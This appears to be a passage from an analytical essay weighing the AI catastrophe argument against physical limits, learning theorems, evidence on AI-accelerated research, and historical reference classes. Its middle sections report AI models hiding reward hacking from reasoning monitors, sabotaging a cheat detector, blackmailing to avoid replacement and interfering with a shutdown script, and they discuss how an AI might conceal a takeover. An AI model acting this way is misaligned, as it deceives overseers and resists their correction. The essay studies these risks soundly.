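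The mathematical results also bear on the theorems about learning, since they are another example of a task with structure that a machine can exploit. If the photographs in Guerzhoy's example were replaced with pairs of problems and proofs, the Ingenia theorem would wrongly imply that learning anything useful about proving theorems is intractable.

In one of the October results, OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about intractability that computer scientists had relied on for 25 years. The hypothesis concerns a standard logic puzzle, in which a number of yes-or-no switches must be set so that a list of conditions all hold. Roughly, it was that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of switches. As *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, the refutation doesn't show that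 such puzzles are easy. It also doesn't overturn the Ingenia theorem, which depends on a weaker assumption.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the refutation's algorithm simply tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. No computer could store a puzzle that large. A theorem about growth rates can therefore prove that a problem is easier than people thought without making a difference to any case we will ever meet. Similarly, a proof that a problem is intractable in general may not affect the cases that matter.

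The proofs have no bearing on whether AI would have harmful aims or could overcome human resistance. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) defends the importance of the October results but knows of no direct practical use for any of them.

### Physical limits

Physics limits computation. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. An AI whose intelligence grew without limit, or whose speed kept doubling forever, would therefore contradict well-confirmed physics.

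Superhuman AI would only have to outperform the human brain, which operates far below these limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough power to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's limit. By common estimates, at most about 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Even if each signal counted as a thousand bit erasures, the limit would be thousands of times higher than the brain's rate. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, over a million times slower than electrical signals in a cable. A data centre can also use millions of times more power than a brain.

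These figures show only that the laws of physics allow abilities far above human ones. They don't show that anyone can build superhuman AI, because fast hardware is useless without the right program. The second claim is also compatible with those laws, since it requires AI research to speed up only for a while.

### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only ten more days. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10¹¹⁰ times more accurate. Greater intelligence cannot remove this limit, so the claim that an AI could predict the details of the weather or of human history decades ahead would contradict established mathematics and physics.

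Controlling events does not always require predicting them in detail. A pilot can land in gusty wind without forecasting the gusts, because she keeps correcting her course. A strong chess player beats a weak one without knowing which moves the weak one will make. Critics sometimes conclude that AI could not outwit humanity because people are at least as unpredictable as the weather, but this assumes that control depends on detailed prediction. People who resisted an AI would also be no better at long-range prediction than the AI, so they would gain no advantage from chaos.

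Chaos should still lower our credence in some stories about AI. A 20-step plan that depends on how particular people react will probably fail if nobody can adjust it along the way, however clever its author is. The fifth claim doesn't depend on such plans.

### Molecular machines

Some writers imagine a superhuman AI overcoming human resistance with molecular machines that build things atom by atom and copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler described such machines in 1986 and called them assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that they were impossible. He wrote that an assembler would have to hold every nearby atom in place to control a chemical reaction. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

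Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, much as enzymes do. Ribosomes in living cells already build proteins from instructions. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but objected that they work in water, which severely limits what they can make; no living thing produces a crystal of silicon, for example. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water or enzymes.

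The exchange didn't settle what such machines could make. Smalley's objection counts against an assembler that could build any structure, but not against molecular machines in general, because bacteria are full of them and copy themselves. Assemblers are also only one way an AI might overcome resistance. Suppose someone thinks that assemblers would give an AI a 30% chance of success and that other means, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, would independently give it a 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is then 44%. If this person learns that assemblers are impossible, they should lower their estimate to 20%, not to zero.

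### Moral truth and harmful aims

The third claim usually rests on the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that an AI better than people in virtually all domains would also be better at ethics, and would therefore realise that it shouldn't kill everyone in order to win at Go or make more paperclips.

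Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that understanding an ethical idea doesn't mean acting on it. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might consider switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a mistake. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy all its paperclips unless it switched.

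This reasoning fails if there is an objective morality that any intelligent agent would follow. But Häggström points out that this requires three disputed philosophical theses: that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and that discovering them would compel it to act on them (moral internalism). He admits that his paperclip example is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal, which someone who accepted all three theses would deny.

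Suppose someone gives moral realism a 50% chance of being true, cognitivism a 60% chance if realism is true, and internalism a 30% chance if both are. The probability that all three are true is then 9%. If she would otherwise give an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, she should lower her estimate to about 18%. Even that reduction assumes that objective morality would protect us. Häggström mentions Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that discovers that only pleasure matters and replaces people with something that feels more of it.

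The AI catastrophe argument also needs only a much weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's goals might drift towards one of several end points. Many goals would then be unstable, which would contradict the thesis, but the third claim would still be true if any of the end points were harmful to people. Some people already behave badly despite considerable intelligence and a good grasp of ethics.

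Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that a machine can never have a will or consciousness, because no mathematics can model them. A critic could use this against the third and fourth claims by arguing that something without a will can't have aims or seek power. But even if Landgrebe and Smith are right, a system can be dangerous without a will in their sense. A chess program has no will, but it reliably moves towards checkmate and takes the opponent's pieces on the way. A more capable system that selected real-world actions by how well they led to some outcome could acquire money or computers in the same way. Whether such systems would do this depends on how they work, and the philosophy of the will doesn't settle that question.

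The sixth claim contradicts no law at all, since nothing in science protects a species from extinction or from losing control of its future.

| Claim | Law or theorem said to be broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can surpass people at nearly all cognitive work | Gödel's theorem | No conflict. Surpassing people doesn't require a machine to prove its own Gödel statement |
| 1. The same | Limits on modelling complex systems | No conflict. Landgrebe and Smith predict that researchers will fail, but no law requires it |
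| 1. The same | The Ingenia theorem | No conflict. It covers arbitrary patterns, not human behaviour |
| 1. The same | No-free-lunch theorems | No conflict. Real problems have regularities |
| 1 and 2. The same, and AI can speed up its own development | Physical limits on computation | Unlimited intelligence conflicts with physics. Superhuman intelligence and a temporary speed-up don't |
| 3. Capable systems can have harmful aims | Objective morality that binds every intelligent agent | A conflict only if three disputed theses are all true, so a modest reduction in credence |
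| 4. Such systems would tend to seek power | None, though a critic could appeal to the impossibility of modelling a will | No conflict. Selecting actions by their results doesn't require a will |
| 5. They could overcome human resistance | Chaos | Exact long-range prediction conflicts with established science. Correcting course along the way doesn't |
| 5. The same | The chemistry of molecular assemblers | An assembler that could build anything may well be impossible, but the claim doesn't need one |
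| 6. The result could be extinction or permanent loss of control | None | No conflict |

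## Which steps of the AI catastrophe argument have a known mechanism

A claim can be consistent with every law of nature and still have no known mechanism that would make it true. The six claims in the AI catastrophe argument differ a good deal in how well their mechanisms are known. Researchers have observed the relevant process for some claims, but for others they have only modelled it in mathematics or artificial tests, or sketched it in words.

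The claim that machines can surpass people at nearly all cognitive work is fairly well supported by a known mechanism. Developers have a system attempt tasks, then adjust its internal numbers to make success more likely. Nobody has a theory that predicts which abilities will result, but the process has produced systems that find proofs mathematicians had missed for decades. It may work less well in subjects where success is harder to check.

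### AI research that speeds itself up

If AI helps researchers improve AI, the improved AI can help them more, and so on. But each discovery tends to be harder than the last, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask whether the loop could overcome these diminishing returns. The answer depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

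Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research a day. But by the definition of r, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each new doubling of efficiency. Therefore:

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the second takes about four months, the third takes three, and the first ten take about 20 months in total. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months, so ten take five years. If r is 0.5, the second takes a year, the third takes two, and ten would take more than 500 years.

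No loop could accelerate forever, because r must fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Eth and Davidson argue from past improvements in algorithms that r could be high enough for a runaway loop. But the evidence leaves r uncertain. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use values from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both loops that accelerate and loops that fade. Training a new system from scratch also takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power, which faster thinking doesn't supply. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both obstacles, but their arguments are about research that nobody has yet completely automated.

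Some evidence now comes from the eleven weeks that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), a speed-up of 1.3-fold or 3-fold wouldn't have surprised METR's staff. On an index that combines many tests, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

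These figures could be too high. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Outside readers therefore have to treat much of the report as testimony, though fairly good testimony, because METR took no payment and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material.

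If overall progress doubled, researchers would be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the rate with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra guesses about ten times, to allow for easy discoveries having run out. Some Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought.

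Google's experience looks different. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, states in a heading that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and then finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

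The report and the interview conflict less than they seem to. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 64% of the time it used to, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast, and the lab's progress speeds up by less than that if experiments are the bottleneck. AI could therefore be a major help without clearly accelerating the lab's overall results. Things may also have changed between the two statements. Where they do conflict, the report deserves more weight, because it was an attempt to assess the whole process, while the interview was a general remark by someone with products to promote.

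AI speeds up at least some AI research, and at one company it has probably sped up overall progress. That doesn't settle whether the loop will accelerate, because a company that adopts a very useful tool can also work twice as fast for a year and then slow down as discoveries get harder. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. Outsiders therefore have only models of the loop's future course, although researchers have observed the loop itself.

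### How training can produce harmful aims

Developers can rarely score exactly what they want from a system, so they score something close to it. If they want a program that works, they may give the system a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. The system can earn the point by writing a good program or by writing one that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Suppose that on hard tasks the first method succeeds 30% of the time and the second 90%. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned points, so once the system happens to find the second method, it will tend to use it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the system wanting to deceive anyone.

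Google described a case of this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected what a model wrote in its reasoning, the working notes it produces before an answer. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and not part of any product. During the run, features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

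If the number of hacks rose in step with those features, then for every 11 silent hacks at the start there were about 46 at the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, Google found that talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which ordinary training for high scores could have produced anyway. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

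Reward hacking does not amount to a lasting hostile aim. A model that cheats on a test may have no tendency to do harm when there is no score to gain. A lasting aim would show up in many kinds of situations and guide plans over long periods, and the system might protect it from correction. Seeing a model cheat does little to show whether it has a lasting hostile aim. If 90% of models without such an aim would cheat when a test made it easy, and 95% of models with one would, then seeing a model cheat has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

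In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

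A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat often do other bad things. Telling it that cheating was allowed mostly broke this link, so the misbehaviour looks more like a role that training can encourage or discourage than a fixed aim. The result also shows that harmful tendencies can spread well beyond the behaviour that developers rewarded by mistake.

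An aim that left out human welfare could be dangerous in a capable enough AI system even without hostility, but the catastrophe argument also requires that aim to last. Häggström's reasoning about the paperclip-making AI suggests that a final goal would usually last, though he leaves open how often such a system would reconsider its goals, which may depend on how people design it. Researchers have observed how training produces unwanted behaviour and have seen that behaviour spread in the laboratory, but they have only argued that it would become a lasting aim.

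### The theorem about seeking power

The usual argument that AI would seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal. Häggström attributes this thesis, called instrumental convergence, to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A system whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it stays switched on, improves itself and acquires resources. The same steps would help a system whose goal is to cure a disease.

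Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and always chooses the actions that give the highest total reward. Suppose action A leaves open a copy of every future that action B leaves open, and possibly others. They prove that if any list of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour A as favour B. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the comparison depends on how many final situations each action leaves within reach.

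In a simple example, an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. If the rewards of the ten states are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice for 90% of possible goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how its environment works and always finds the best plan. It also assumes that goals are spread over the states without favouring any of them. This last assumption matters most for AI, because developers don't pick goals at random. If training has a 95% chance of making a system accept being switched off, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal, the chance that it will resist is 90% of 5%, or 4.5%. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed that similar results hold for many agents that don't plan perfectly, but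 a theorem about most possible goals can't determine which goals training will produce.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even granting that an agent's desires are random, he finds that rationality biases it only towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or keep more choices open for later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the view that superhuman AI will probably lead to catastrophe.

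Gallow is right that keeping options open is much less than seizing power. A system could keep plenty of options open by finishing its work and waiting for the next request. But a switched-off system has no later choices, so the bias he finds seems to cover some cases of self-preservation. A weak bias in each decision could also matter in a system that makes millions of decisions, though only if their effects add up.

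Experiments have tested whether real models behave this way. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both leading models at the time, tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the cases where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in less than 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested.

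Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials to finish a set of mathematics problems. It still interfered in seven trials when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions stating that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the interference stopped. The model had probably been trying to complete its task under unclear instructions, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. More recently, Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it.

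These tests show that models can work out self-preserving actions, and that whether they take them depends heavily on instructions and training. Nobody has shown that a model consistently takes such actions in ordinary use to serve a goal of its own. Power-seeking therefore has a mechanism that researchers have modelled mathematically and produced in artificial situations.

### Predicting a win without its moves

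Someone who plays chess against a much stronger player can be confident of losing without being able to say how. To predict every move, they would have to be as good as their opponent. This is the standard reply to the common objection that nobody can say how an AI would defeat humanity.

The reply is correct about chess. Under the rating system that most chess organisations use, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. This prediction is based on the results of past games, which show both how strong the players are and how much strength matters in chess, so it can be made without knowing any moves. There is no such record for a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI, so confidence about the outcome has to be based on something else.

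Skill doesn't decide every contest. At noughts and crosses, a careful child can always draw against the best player in the world, because extra skill makes no difference. A grandmaster with only a king can't checkmate a beginner with a full set of pieces. Chess players normally start with equal forces and can't switch each other off, but people resisting an AI would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the computers it ran on. People could also avoid the contest by not building the AI or by limiting what it controls.

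But an AI might not reveal the contest until it was in a strong position, and people may give it control of important systems because it is useful. A real conflict also leaves far more room for skill than noughts and crosses, since persuasion, invention and planning all help. The analogy is therefore stronger for an AI that already has wide access to the world than for one that people can still isolate and switch off.

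Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a conflict would resemble an even game of chess, which the AI would win 95% of the time. Otherwise, she thinks it would resemble a game in which people start with a large advantage and the AI wins 10% of the time. Her credence in an AI victory is then 44%. Someone who was certain that the conflict would resemble an even game would say 95%, and the difference comes entirely from that assumption.

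### Extinction and the formula for missing mechanisms

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that killing everyone would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, but they could not rule it out. An AI would need to intend extinction, gain control of important physical systems, survive without people to maintain it, and persuade or deceive people to avoid discovery. The study also suggests that such a threat would develop slowly enough for people to have a chance to notice and respond.

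Extinction is therefore the step with the least developed mechanism. People have sketched how it might happen, but nobody has described a complete route that would clearly work. By the formula for missing mechanisms, this gap multiplies the odds by 1 − k, where k is the probability that people would have found such a route by now if one existed.

Suppose someone had a credence of 40% that a superhuman AI could cause extinction if it tried, before she considered whether anyone had found a route. Her credence should fall to about 12% if k is 0.8, but only to about 32% if k is 0.3.

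The lower value of k seems closer to the truth. Few people have studied the question in depth, and those who find a dangerous route have good reason not to publish it. A route might also depend on inventions that people haven't made yet. The chess analogy explains why a weaker player would fail to foresee a stronger one's plan. But k shouldn't be zero, because any plan would have to reach people in remote places and keep the machines running afterwards, and people know a good deal about how hard both would be.

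A low k limits how much the lack of a known route should lower the claim's probability, but it doesn't support the claim. If superhuman plans are entirely beyond human foresight, the lack of a known route doesn't change the odds, and the original 40% still needs a justification. Someone who arrived at 40% partly because nobody could explain how extinction would happen has already lowered their estimate for that reason.

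Permanent loss of human control is easier to explain than extinction, since it doesn't require anyone to die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how it could happen without a conflict. Companies and governments respond to people's needs partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied most of the work, that dependence would weaken, and organisations that kept people in charge might lose out to those that didn't. This kind of competition is familiar, but nobody has measured whether it would be strong enough to remove human control altogether, or whether people could still reverse the change once they noticed it. Credence in the final claim should cover both loss of control and extinction, so a person who lowers her estimate of extinction from 40% to 32% should lower her estimate of the two together by less.

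## Precedent and the burden of proof in the AI catastrophe argument

Humanity has never died out or lost control of its future, and many people think this puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who predicts that AI will cause either. They often cite the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Whether the slogan applies depends on why they think the claim is extraordinary.

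### Two demands for extraordinary evidence

In *Epistemics*, Thorstad addresses the demand to effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He lists claims they make that "most observers regard as extraordinary", including that humanity faces a very high existential risk and that AI and the world economy may grow extremely fast. He says it isn't enough to show that such things are physically possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

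That is a fair standard, but Thorstad's post doesn't explain why these claims should start with a low prior. Its worked examples are Robin Hanson's view that secret groups, perhaps from beyond Earth, may be behind some UFO sightings, and Yudkowsky's claim that the Bank of Japan's policies cost the country trillions of dollars. Both can be judged against a relevant record, since reports of ghosts and Bigfoot usually turn out to be mistakes, and amateurs who contradict a central bank are usually wrong. For the claims about AI and existential risk, the post relies instead on how most observers react, which may reflect only unfamiliarity. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), a later paper by Thorstad, gives better grounds. It argues, among other things, that new ideas become harder to find, which is an objection to the mechanism of runaway growth.

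The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar demand. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. One premise it attributes to Andreessen is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* suggests why he finds the claim of AI catastrophe extraordinary. He argues that AI has no goals of its own because it is code, not a living thing, and he compares people who fear it to earlier apocalyptic cults. The argument about goals concerns mechanism, and it fails for the same reason as the argument from the philosophy of the will, since a chess program isn't alive either. The comparison with cults is an appeal to precedent.

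Truong and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk seldom begin with a disputed fact. Across thousands of pairs of opposing arguments, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned facts, half as many as expected from the number of factual premises. The arguments came from podcast guests, who are not a random sample, but the result fits the dispute over precedent. Both sides know that no technology has destroyed humanity, but they disagree about what this implies for AI.

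### Earlier technologies and false alarms

The most reassuring reference class is earlier technologies. Suppose we count 200 major ones, from the plough to the smartphone. None of them wiped out humanity, so the rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, that the next one will. But the fact that an event hasn't happened before is evidence against it only if its causes were present at the time. People did the planning for all 200 technologies, so the record is weak evidence about a technology that plans better than people do.

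The record of safety improvements has a similar limit. Truong and colleagues contrast the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects people to develop countermeasures as they have before, with Roman Yampolskiy, who replies that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. Aircraft became safe largely because engineers studied crashes. This precedent supports LeCun if AI failures start small and worsen gradually, but it offers little reassurance if the first serious failure would be final.

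Failed predictions of doom weaken the evidence that a new prediction provides. Suppose prominent people predicted disaster from half of all harmless technologies and would predict it from every dangerous one. A prediction of disaster would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, so it would only double the odds that a technology was dangerous. But the false alarms don't make disaster less probable than it was before anyone raised the alarm. Some alarms that seem false may also have been justified. Sceptics often cite the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing software to prevent those failures.

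### Steady growth and sudden jumps

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and output per person in the richest countries by about 2%. Economists who study the question often call growth above 30% a year "explosive". After 200 years without such growth, the rule of succession gives a chance of 74/275, or about 27%, of at least one such year by 2100. That estimate is too high, because the rule assumes an even chance of explosive growth in the first year. Starting with a 1 in 300 chance for that year and updating on the same record gives about 13%. So the record doesn't make explosive growth this century very improbable, even if we ignore everything that is new about AI.

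Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during those 200 years without making the world economy grow explosively. If AI is another technology of that kind, the record is a good guide. But people did nearly all the research throughout the period, and it takes about 25 years to raise and train a researcher. If AI could do the research, the number of researchers could grow as fast as factories could make chips, which was not possible in any year of the record.

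Over a longer record, economic growth has jumped suddenly. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Hanson divided history into eras of hunting, farming and industry. He estimated that growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. The economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. A jump of similar size would shorten that to between three weeks and three months.

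Two jumps in economic growth in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, which would give about a 1.5% chance of another by 2100. But the economy barely changed for most of that time, so it may be better to count doublings than years. Farming economies doubled roughly ten times before industry began, and the industrial economy has doubled about seven times. If the next jump also comes after ten doublings, at 15 years each, it would happen in the 2070s. Neither estimate is very reliable, because there have been only two jumps and one completed interval between them.

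A jump in growth is also different from a catastrophe. Many peoples lost their land and independence because of farming and industry, but the human population multiplied. This reference class is therefore relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development, but hardly relevant to whether AI would cause human extinction.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about such comparisons on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own programming might go from modest abilities to vastly superhuman ones in weeks or even hours. He denied that farming and industry were good precedents, because human brains stayed the same through both, whereas an AI would be redesigning its own mind. Hanson replied that it is too easy to invent new theories about unprecedented events, so we should prefer ideas, such as economists' models of growth, that have already passed tests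 on cases we know well. He agreed that an economy based on AI might grow much faster, but he doubted that one AI could outgrow the rest of the world combined, because useful ideas leak and firms trade.

Yudkowsky was right that the earlier jumps lacked the cause he had in mind, but that only means the record of those jumps is uninformative about the effects of that cause. He still needed evidence for his prediction of weeks or hours, such as a measurement of how quickly research gets harder, and he had none. Hanson's point about leaking ideas has held up fairly well so far, since several companies have stayed close to one another. But people still did much of the research during that time, so this doesn't yet test Yudkowsky's prediction.

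### Species that met a more capable one

The most alarming reference class is animals that encountered humans. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues estimated in 2004 that about two-thirds of the genera of large mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread across the continents, although the climate was changing too. But fewer than 2% of all mammal species have died out since 1500. The extinction rate we infer for humanity therefore depends heavily on whether we think it resembles those large mammals or a typical mammal. The record is worse for loss of control than for extinction, because most of the surviving large animals live only where people let them.

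The causes in these cases were hunting and competition for land. A superhuman AI would be a similar cause only if its aims conflicted with ours and we couldn't stop it. Those are the third and fifth claims of the catastrophe argument, so using two-thirds as a prior for the conclusion assumes much of what the argument is supposed to establish. Mammoths also couldn't influence what their hunters wanted, whereas people train AI systems and can test them before giving them power.

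### Karnofsky on claims that seem too wild

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to measure the burden of proof. He suggests that when a claim strikes us as too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very improbable. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, we think of the millions of startups that weren't. This is useful because it turns a feeling into a reference class that people can examine.

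Karnofsky applies it to AI that could automate scientific research, which he thought had about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. One report he cites estimates the chance from little more than how long and how hard people have been trying. If they began in 1956 and had a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, 65 years of failure would leave a chance of about 18% by 2100. The report's best guess, which also accounts for the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, is 20%. Moving from 20% to two-thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.

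Karnofsky also gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. He accepts a prior of about 1 in 1,000, even after allowing for how unusual recent centuries have been, so he needs a likelihood ratio between about 180 and 430 to reach that estimate. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"* argues that his claims are vague and seem to shift. This matters because the burden of proof is at least 20 times heavier for the second claim than for the first. Neither is a claim that AI will be catastrophic.

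Karnofsky also considers past hype about AI. According to a review he cites, excessive optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts in the following years discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. The record of failed predictions of human-level AI is therefore shorter than people often suppose.

### Two readers with the same evidence

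Suppose two readers have studied the same experiments and agree that everything they have learned about AI is four times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe this century as if it won't. One treats AI as the next major technology and starts with a 1 in 202 probability of catastrophe. Her odds rise from 1:201 to 4:201, or a probability of about 2%. The other treats AI as the arrival of a more capable species and starts at 20%, between the figures for all mammals and for large ones. His odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a probability of 50%.

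The two sides already agree about the experiments, so arguing about them further would not settle the dispute. They would do better to discuss whether AI is more like a plough or like a band of hunters, which depends on what aims AI systems will have and how much people will be able to control them.

A third reader who can't decide between the two classes can give weight to both. If she gives one-fifth to the species class and four-fifths to the technology class, her prior is about 4.4%, and the same evidence raises it to about 16%. Nine-tenths of that prior comes from the species class, which she thinks is probably wrong. To stay near 2%, she would have to be almost certain that the comparison with displaced species is irrelevant.

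### An experiment in persuasion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed this strongly to work out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

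Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk, so the sceptics' arguments account for little of the drop. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under an AI's permanent control would not have counted, so these estimates cover only part of the sixth claim.

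The groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

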